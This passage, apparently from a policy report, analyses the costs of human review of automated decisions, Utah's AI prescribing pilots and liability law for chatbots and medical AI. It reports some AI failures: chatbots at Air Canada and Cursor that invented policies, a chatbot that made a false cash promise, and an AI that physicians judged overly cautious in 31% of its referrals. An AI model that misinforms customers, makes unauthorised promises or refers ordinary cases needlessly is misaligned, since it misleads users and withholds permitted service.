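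Giving the human reviewer and the AI different parts of the task may help more than having both judge the same case. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) collected, human-AI combinations did better when the work was divided this way, but that comparison was exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways too. On appeal, a nurse could ask the patient questions that were not in the app and take a better photograph, and the software could then judge the case again with the additional facts. Some errors don't need a second opinion. If a woman and her dog are mixed up in a hospital's records, someone has to correct the record and run the software again.

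New evidence often makes the choice of reviewer less important. If the dermatologist and the app assess the mole differently, a biopsy can show which is right. If the mole isn't worrying enough for a biopsy, a second photograph three months later will show whether it has changed. Similarly, the courier's location data can resolve the dispute over the coat. Tests can be wrong, and some carry risks, so it makes sense to order one only if the result could change the decision.

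## What human review costs and how it can be rationed

A biopsy can settle a disagreement about a mole, but someone has to pay for it and for the clinician who orders it. The yearly cost of an appeal route is

cost = number of decisions × share appealed × cost per review

Most of the cost of a review is the reviewer's pay for the time it takes. A company that makes a million decisions a year, receives appeals against 1% of them and spends $150 on each review pays $1.5 million a year.

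The cost per net corrected error shows better than that total whether the money is well spent. It is the cost of all the reviews divided by the number of net corrections, which is the errors reviewers correct minus the right answers they change to wrong ones. In the earlier example of a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, 95 reviews produced about 21.5 net corrections. At $150 each, the reviews cost $14,250, or about $660 per net corrected error.

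### What makes a correction expensive

Let *c* be the cost of a review, *e* the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, and *r* the reviewer's accuracy. On average, each appeal produces *er* corrections and (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) new errors. The difference simplifies to *e* + *r* − 1, so

cost per net corrected error = *c* / (*e* + *r* − 1)

If *e* and *r* add up to 1 or less, review achieves nothing, however much is spent on it. If everyone appealed twice as often, the total cost and the number of corrections would both double, so each correction would cost the same. The cost per correction rises when the extra appeals come mainly from people whose cases were decided correctly.

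The table shows this for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were misdiagnosed. In every row, half of the misdiagnosed patients appeal and each review costs $150.

| Share of correctly diagnosed patients who appeal | Reviewer right 70% of the time | Right 80% | Right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $340 | $280 | $220 |
| 5% | $660 | $460 | $310 |
| 10% | $2,600 | $950 | $490 |
| 20% | No net corrections | $8,600 | $900 |

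An accurate reviewer can be worth a much higher fee. In the 5% row, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time and cost $300 per case would make more than twice as many net corrections as the $150 reviewer who was right 70% of the time. Each net correction would also cost slightly less, at about $630.

Reviewers' pay understates the cost of review where reviewers are scarce. If $150 buys about 39 minutes of a physician's time, each $660 correction uses nearly three hours, enough for about a dozen 15-minute appointments. The patients who would have had those appointments lose access to that time.

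Delay can cost more than the review. American hospitals spend an average of roughly $3,000 per patient per day. A patient only waiting for a place in a nursing facility costs less, but five days would still cost far more than a $150 review.

### Prices for a person's time

Wages give a rough idea of what a review costs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median physician earns at least $239,200 a year, or $115 an hour, and the median customer service representative earned about $21 an hour in 2024. In its impact analyses, the Medicare agency CMS usually doubles wages to account for benefits and overhead. On that basis, a physician costs at least $230 an hour, and a 12-minute call about a missing coat costs the shop about $8.

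Automated contact is much cheaper than contact with a person. The British government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) estimated that a digital transaction with a central government department cost about a twentieth as much as one by phone. Gartner's 2019 figures were $8.01 per contact with a person and $0.10 per self-service contact, though Gartner sells advice to companies that are considering automation. Both estimates predate chatbots built on large language models, which probably cost more to run than a web page.

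Human review can still be worthwhile in a dispute over $60. If half of the customers who appeal are right and the human agent decides 90% of cases correctly, review at $8 per call costs about $20 for each net correction (errors fixed minus correct decisions overturned).

California legislators had no official estimate of what AB 1609's duty to provide human agents would cost companies. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) covers only the state's costs. Its estimates are at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for enforcement staff, if the state's Department of Justice hires any, and about $1,000 for an hour of courtroom time. The Assembly privacy committee quoted a business coalition's warning of "massive costs" but gave no figure. The coalition was objecting to the March version of the bill, which would have required some online companies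 to open phone lines. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that chatbots save companies money and take up customers' time, but estimated neither amount. Legislators therefore couldn't tell whether the bill would cost companies more than it saved customers.

Hospitals spent an average of about $44 per claim contesting health insurers' denials in 2022, according to a survey by Premier, a company that buys supplies for them. That figure excludes the cost of conducting the reviews. A 2023 federal rule lets arbitrators charge between $200 and $840 to decide a single payment dispute between an insurer and a medical provider. The fee shows roughly what an outside decision costs, although these disputes concern prices rather than whether a patient needs care.

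Reviewing the roughly 470,000 appeals against Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would have cost about $70 million at $150 per appeal, or $2 per member. That is a small sum for an insurer, although it excludes the cost of the care approved on appeal.

### Appeals written by AI

The effort of writing an appeal has helped keep the number of appeals down. Claimable and Counterforce Health now use AI to draft patients' appeals against insurance denials. Claimable charges patients about $40, and Counterforce Health is free for them.

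HEALTH CARE un-covered describes how Donald Grant, whose spinal cord was deteriorating, sought coverage for a surgeon outside UnitedHealthcare's network. With Claimable's help, he sent an eleven-page appeal in which he cited federal regulations and demanded that no algorithm be used in the decision. UnitedHealthcare approved the surgery. Grant had also copied in state officials, reporters and the head of the company whose health plan was paying, so it is unclear how much the letter itself contributed.

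Claimable has reported that about 80% of its appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about the same share of all appealed denials in 2024, so the figure isn't evidence that Claimable's AI wins cases that patients would otherwise lose.

Research on financial complaints provides better evidence. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. Shin and Kim found that complaints probably written with AI were more likely to win relief, but people who use AI may also have stronger cases or be more persistent. Neither finding shows that AI increased the number of complaints, and there is still no good measurement of AI's effect on the number of insurance appeals.

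The potential increase is large because patients appeal so few denials. If they had appealed all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, reviews at $150 each would have cost about $615 million, or $18 per member. The appeals would also have been weaker on average. If 13% of all denials were wrong, as in the inspector general's 2019 sample, reviewers would have to be right more than 87% of the time to correct more errors than they introduced.

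AI could also make appeals better. It can remind a patient to attach the therapist's notes, which makes the reviewer's job easier, and it can help people pursue valid claims they would otherwise have given up. But if it turns a one-page letter into eleven pages, the letter takes longer to read, and insurers may respond by having software summarize it.

### Ways to limit the number of reviews

Reserving human review for serious harm is the most obvious way to save money. The technology industry association CCIA recommends this in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), its comments on Colorado's rules. Some of the factors it lists, such as the severity of the harm, are also in Colorado's "commercially reasonable" test, but it adds the number of decisions the system makes and the cost of review relative to the value at stake. CCIA warns that too many minor cases would take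 resources away from people who have lost a job or been refused one.

A company knows the sum in dispute but usually not how much it matters to the customer, so a minimum dollar amount for human review can exclude someone who needed a disputed $60 for food. For very small sums, paying the claim without a review may be cheaper. Spending $8 on a call to investigate a $5 claim makes sense only if paying such claims automatically would attract fraud.

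CCIA would also consider whether the person has identified a specific factual error or merely disagrees with the result. This would help the coat customer, who can say the parcel never came, but it would work badly for a patient who is worried about her mole and can't say what the app got wrong.

Fees reduce the number of appeals, but they don't necessarily screen out the weak ones. US federal rules cap the fee for an outside review of a health insurance denial at $25, refunded if the patient wins. In 2013, Britain began charging up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal, and claims fell by about two-thirds. If people with weak cases had been the most likely to stay away, the success rate should have risen, but the UK Supreme Court noted that it had fallen. The court struck down the fees in 2017.

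Deadlines for appealing are cheap to administer, but they exclude people who are slow to file, however strong their claims, and sick people are often slow. Queues have a similar effect. In a company's survey quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only about 13% of all respondents said they would wait 11 minutes or more. Many callers, including some with good claims, could therefore give up before AB 1609's 15-minute target.

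Limiting the time per review saves money only if reviewers stay accurate enough. In the $660 example, suppose the company halved both the time and the cost of each review. If the reviewer's accuracy then fell from 70% to below 59%, each net correction would cost more than before.

In automated first review, software reconsiders each appealed decision in light of any new evidence, grants the clear cases and sends the rest to a person. The shop's software could check the courier's location data and refund the coat at once. This approach is safest where the software can grant appeals but not reject them, because a wrongly refused customer still reaches a human. It suits diagnosis less well, since changing a result from "harmless" to "suspicious" can itself do harm.

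Random audits can find errors that nobody reported, but they are inefficient when errors are rare. In the example of 1,000 app users, a clinician who checked a random 5% of the 884 clear results would read 44 files and find an average of 0.1 missed illnesses. Reviewing 44 appeals would find an average of 0.3. The audit's advantage is that it can measure the error rate, as with the inspector general's sample of denials.

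### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different approach, in which human review decreases as the software builds a track record. The state can temporarily waive its rules for companies that test AI under supervision. Since October 5, 2026, Nolla Health's app has prescribed acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. In a pilot that began earlier, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that patients already take.

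The review schedules below come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and, for Doctronic, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both parties have signed.

| Physician's role | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
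| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Checks a sample | At least 10%, monthly | 5% to 10%, monthly |

The second stage may be looser for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases then. Throughout the pilot, patients can ask for a physician's review at any point, pharmacists can refer a renewal to a physician, and the software must refer complicated cases.

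Prices help explain why the companies want less review. Gizmodo's *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication* reports that Doctronic initially charged $4 for a renewal. It charged $39 for a video visit with a physician. At $230 an hour, $4 buys about one minute of a physician's time, so the company probably loses money on careful reviews in the first stage. If it checked only one renewal in ten, the fees from all ten would pay for about ten minutes of review.

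In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. When the AI instead referred a case for clinical reasons, physicians judged the referral overly cautious 31% of the time.

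If physicians reviewed only the cases the AI didn't recommend, they would see 28 of every 100 requests instead of all of them. The main risk would be in the other 72, which would include about two renewals that neither physician would have accepted, if the early results held.

These figures measure agreement, not whether patients were better off. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could also miss a side effect that the AI never asked about. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a reasonable benchmark, but two physicians who read the same incomplete history can agree on the wrong answer. The state has started an independent evaluation. An early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence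 Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentioned neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about the first stage but not the later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites medical scholarship warning that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

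As in the AMIE study, there were also too few patients to rule out rare harms. If a serious error affected one patient in 200, there would still be an 8% chance that it affected none of Nolla's first 500 patients. This is less worrying for acne creams than for the heart drugs on Doctronic's list.

Nolla's pilot has additional safeguards. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews and that the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and the company's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that those who don't improve are referred to a clinician. A patient whose treatment fails can therefore reach a human even if she never doubted the diagnosis. This works for acne, because she can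 see whether it has improved, but not for an illness that gets worse without symptoms.

### Human attention allocated by risk

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, tested whether AI could direct radiologists to the mammograms that most needed their attention. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

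Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 970 hours of radiologists' time. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with false positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%.

Some of the additional cancers found by screening may never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that the AI procedure was no worse than the standard one.

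The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from allocating readings by risk, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. It didn't test software alone either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Under Utah's final stage, by contrast, most prescriptions go out without any human check.

The skin app's developer could adapt the method by having a clinician read the 10% of clear results with the highest risk scores. If these 88 files included one of the two missed illnesses, the clinician would read 88 files per illness found, compared with nearly 150 through appeals. This review would help a woman who never doubted the app if her mole had a relatively high score, but it would miss illnesses that the app had confidently scored as low risk.

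### Whether mandates deter cheap services

Opponents of mandatory human review argue that it would make useful services more expensive or prevent companies from offering them. InternetWorks, the online companies' association, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that imposing the same service level on everyone would lead to "higher prices or fewer services". The argument is more serious in medicine. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic said that all but five of the state's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Without automated renewals, a patient in one of those areas may run out of blood pressure tablets. Reviewing routine cases also takes up specialists' time, and Nolla's medical adviser asked whether dermatologists should spend theirs on acne or on melanoma.

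The formula for total cost supports part of this argument. If 5% of users appeal and each review costs $150, reviews cost the service $7.50 per user, even if all its decisions were right. Nolla charges about $5 a month. A strict mandate could therefore put an accurate $5 service out of business while barely affecting a $300 one.

Supporters reply that a service may be cheap only because its customers pay for its mistakes. Suppose a shop wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of $60 because of errors in its delivery records. If complaining is so tedious that only 100 customers get their refunds, the shop keeps $54,000 it owes. If easy access to an agent raises that number to 600, the shop refunds another $30,000 and spends about $4,000 on the 500 additional calls. Most of the mandate's apparent cost to the shop is therefore money it already owed. Paying for the calls also gives the shop a reason to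 correct its records.

The supporters' case is stronger for refunds, where an agent can check the facts cheaply and the company profits from its own errors. For a low-cost medical service, requiring a physician to review every objection could leave patients with no service. A nurse could take the first call and refer the patient to a physician if the symptoms or the app's risk score warranted it. If one caller in five needed the $150 physician review and the nurse's time cost $20 per call, the average would be $50 per appeal, or $2.50 per user when 5% appeal.

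## Who is liable when the system or the reviewer is wrong

When an automated decision harms someone and no review corrects it in time, they may be able to claim compensation from the developer, the deployer or the clinician who reviewed the case. Courts have decided few such claims, and the best-known ruling concerned a few hundred Canadian dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17.

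Moffatt reached Air Canada's staff, and in February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline would update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, upheld Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

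Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 for the chatbot's error, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. By his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, but he made two $10 addition errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's award.

The ruling has little authority as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision and that courts are free to ignore it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That criticism is fair on the standard of care, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to say how thoroughly a careful company would test one. But the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools, which makes it easier for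 courts to agree with it.

The customer with the missing coat wouldn't need this ruling. The shop owes her the coat or her money under their contract, whatever the chatbot or an agent tells her, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Misrepresentation would matter if the chatbot made her lose some other right. For example, it might tell her to wait 90 days for the parcel, and she might then miss the 60-day limit for disputing the charge with her card issuer.

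### Later chatbot cases

Most disputes of this kind are too small to be worth a lawsuit. In April 2025, the support bot of the coding-software company Cursor invented a rule that subscribers could use the program on only one device. Some customers cancelled, and the company apologized, but no court had to decide whether it was liable.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled in favour of the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. A user had asked the chatbot about a university campus and received false information. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, and that the company had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about mistakes. The ruling can be reconciled with Moffatt, because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily have checked,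 while no developer can check every fact that a general-purpose chatbot might mention.

In American lawsuits, plaintiffs have gone further and argued that a chatbot can be a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. A federal court allowed design defect claims to proceed in May 2025, despite disclaimers in the terms of service (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*). The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other families have brought similar claims against OpenAI.

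### Negligence and product liability in medicine

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby harmed her. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove negligence, because a competent dermatologist can misread an unusual mole. In the United States, a lay jury often decides the case after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so the patient can usually sue the hospital as well.

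Proving that the mistake caused the harm can be the hardest part of a claim. In the English case of *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim because even with a prompt diagnosis he would probably not have been cured. Courts in some American states would have let him recover damages for the lost chance.

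Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Missing one melanoma doesn't make an app defective, because an app with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as designed. She would have a better case if the developer had advertised a sensitivity of 95% and the app achieved 80%, or if it missed far more cancers on dark skin because of a gap in its training data that the developer could have closed. She could also argue that the app should have told her to see a doctor if the mole changed.

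In the United States, the developer may have a defense called the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts created it for drug manufacturers, which meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. Etkin and Joralemon explain that it may also protect developers whose software advises a clinician, but that its basis disappears when the software advises patients directly. An appeal route falls between these cases because a clinician sees only the patients who object, so the developer could hardly call that clinician an intermediary for everyone else.

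The doctrine may fit badly even when a clinician is involved. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that it assumes a doctor can evaluate the product's risks, but a language model may support a wrong answer with convincing, invented evidence that its developer is better placed to detect than the doctor.

### One missed melanoma, four outcomes

Suppose a health service offers the skin-checking app, the woman's mole is a melanoma, and another doctor finds it a year later. The table lists the likely claims.

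| What happened | Against the developer | Against the health service | Against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service offered no appeal | Defective app or inadequate warning | Unsafe service | None |
| She could have appealed but didn't | Defective app or inadequate warning | Misleading result or badly explained appeal | None |
| The reviewer wrongly upheld "harmless" | Defective app or inadequate warning | Reviewer's negligence or a poor review process | Negligence |
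| The reviewer wrongly overruled an alarm | Probably none | Reviewer's negligence or a poor review process | Negligence |

If the service offered no appeal, she would have to show that a reasonable health service would have provided one. Negligence law has no general rule that every diagnostic tool must offer an appeal, so she would need expert evidence on how comparable services operate. She would also have to prove that she would have appealed and that the reviewer would have found the cancer. The argument fails if she believed the app, because she would have had no reason to appeal. A better argument might be that the service should have had a clinician check the riskier "harmless" results. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, failing to provide human intervention on request is itself a breach, but to get compensation she would still have to prove that the breach caused damage.

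If she could have appealed but didn't, the service may argue that she was partly to blame. Many courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if she were 20% at fault, she would receive $400,000 instead of $500,000. This defense is weak if the app reassured her, because by the reasoning in Moffatt, a customer doesn't have to double-check what a company tells her. It is much stronger if she ignored bleeding for months after the app had told her to request a review if the mole bled.

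If a dermatologist reviewed the photograph and wrongly agreed with the app, the woman would have to prove that a competent dermatologist would have ordered a biopsy. She could also sue the health service for its own failings, such as giving reviewers two minutes per case. The developer might still be liable even if it blamed the dermatologist, because courts often hold that a second person's foreseeable mistake doesn't excuse the first person's, and it is foreseeable that a reviewer will repeat the software's error.

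A dermatologist who overrules the app and orders an unnecessary biopsy does little harm and is seldom negligent. Overruling a correct warning is more dangerous. Suppose the app flags the mole as suspicious and the woman, who dreads surgery, asks for a human review. The dermatologist tells her not to worry, but the mole is cancerous. She has no good claim against the developer, because the app was right, but her lawyer will tell the jury that the dermatologist dismissed a cancer the software had found.

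### What scholars predict

The clinician's responsibility for the final decision is the most settled part of this law. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider AI a tool and hold the professional who uses it responsible. The law is far less clear on whether a doctor can be negligent for ignoring AI or never consulting it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI use is not yet customary enough for a doctor's failure to use it to count as negligence.

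Several scholars expect doctors' liability to change. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors are safest for now if they use AI to confirm their own judgment, but that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice. Etkin and Joralemon predict that doctors may also have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them. In a survey they cite, 29% of American physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI. A doctor who asks could discover that a patient has stopped taking a drug on a chatbot's advice, which would amount to a human review the patient never requested.

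Courts have not yet decided enough cases to support or refute these predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that by September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual but correct AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a physician who received advice from an AI system on a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants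 rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and included German physicians, who act as experts in their country's malpractice cases.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
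| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| High | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| High | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, American participants in 2020 rated the physician 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose. In 2023, agreeing with the AI still helped the physician, but the difference had fallen to 0.42 points. The experiment gives no percentage of jurors who would have found the physician liable.

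In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some were also told either that 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong or that half of its alarms were false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

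| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared worst after dismissing an abnormality that the AI had correctly flagged. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the result was statistically no different from using no AI. Learning the AI's error rates made people more sympathetic to the radiologist, and helped much more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. Bernstein told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that people may think of AI as "magic", which would explain why the error rates had this effect.

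These participants read a short description alone, without lawyers, opposing experts or other jurors to persuade them. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes still matter.

### Why reviewers may agree with the machine

The results give a reviewer a reason to confirm alarms that she believes are false. In the earlier example, 1,000 app users produced 116 alarms, of which 98 were false. Suppose a dermatologist who is right 95% of the time reviews all 116. She clears about 93 of the healthy users and, on average, one of the 18 who are ill. The 93 avoid a biopsy and have no reason to sue her, but the ill patient she cleared can sue and use the app's alarm as evidence. Confirming every alarm would reduce her risk of being sued, but 93 more people would have needless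 biopsies.

This differs from automation bias because the reviewer may see the error and still defer to the software. Training her to question its output wouldn't remove the incentive.

Reviewers may reduce their risk of liability by assessing a case on their own before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

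A deployer could apply this to appeals by giving the reviewer the photograph and the patient's objection first, and showing her the app's result only after she has recorded her own opinion. The evidence on X-rays gave some support to the same procedure as a way to improve accuracy. It takes more time, but the record would also show whether the reviewer had formed her own view.

### The EU's new product liability rules

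The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the developer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, including online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* says the directive covers, for example, health apps designed to diagnose specific diseases.

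Liability is strict, so the woman with the mole wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. She would still have to prove that the app was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts haven't decided how many missed cancers the public must accept from a diagnostic app.

The directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove her claim. If she shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. Claims expire three years after the injured person learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

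The directive also provides that if a defective app and a careless reviewer together cause harm, the reviewer's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may later seek a contribution from the reviewer. The patient's own fault can reduce the amount owed. A deployer isn't normally a manufacturer, but it becomes liable as one if it sells the app under its own brand, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. This could affect a health service that puts its own name on a bought-in app.

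The rules won't help the customer with the missing coat, because they cover injury, property damage and loss of data, but not refused refunds. They may not help users of an existing app either, because software already on the market stays under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial update could bring such software under the new directive.

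By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a law to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive, according to Jones Day, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The United Kingdom is only consulting on a similar change, and the Law Commission expects to report in late 2027.

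A companion proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients sue deployers and clinicians by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims over a careless review therefore still depend on each country's negligence law. A European patient may now find it easier to sue the company that built an app than the health service that provided it.

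### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prohibits an argument much like Air Canada's. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The act doesn't make anyone liable by itself, since the claimant still has to prove her case. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other people, including the human reviewer.

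Colorado's new act limits how developers and deployers may shift liability to each other by contract. Under an indemnity clause, one company agrees to pay if the other is held liable. From January 1, 2027, such a clause is void if it protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own violations of anti-discrimination law through automated decisions. A developer keeps its protection, however, if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended and the developer supplied the required documentation. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance.

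The limit is narrow, so a hospital could still agree to pay for every melanoma a developer's app misses, as long as the claims are for ordinary negligence or a defective product. That agreement might fail if patients showed that the app unlawfully discriminated by missing more cancers on dark skin. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes their liability as several, so each pays only its own share. If the developer is bankrupt, the claimant may lose the developer's share.

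### Insurance for AI that prescribes

Insurance matters most where software acts without a clinician, because a doctor's malpractice policy normally covers the doctor's own negligence. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, had obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI. The policy improves an injured patient's chance of collecting compensation, but it doesn't determine what she must prove. No court has decided whether software can fall short of a doctor's standard of care.

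The price of insurance could limit cheap medical services as much as the price of human review. If a serious error leads to a $500,000 payment and happens once in 125,000 renewals, the expected cost is $4 per renewal, which is Doctronic's entire initial fee. An insurer can't estimate such a small risk from a few thousand cases, so it has to guess, charge a wide margin or limit the payout.

Other insurers have become more cautious. Many American insurers use standard policy wording that, since January 2026, has included optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist cover for losses from underperforming AI, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls well below its original level. That cover might not apply to a chatbot that had always misstated the bereavement policy.

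### The moral crumple zone

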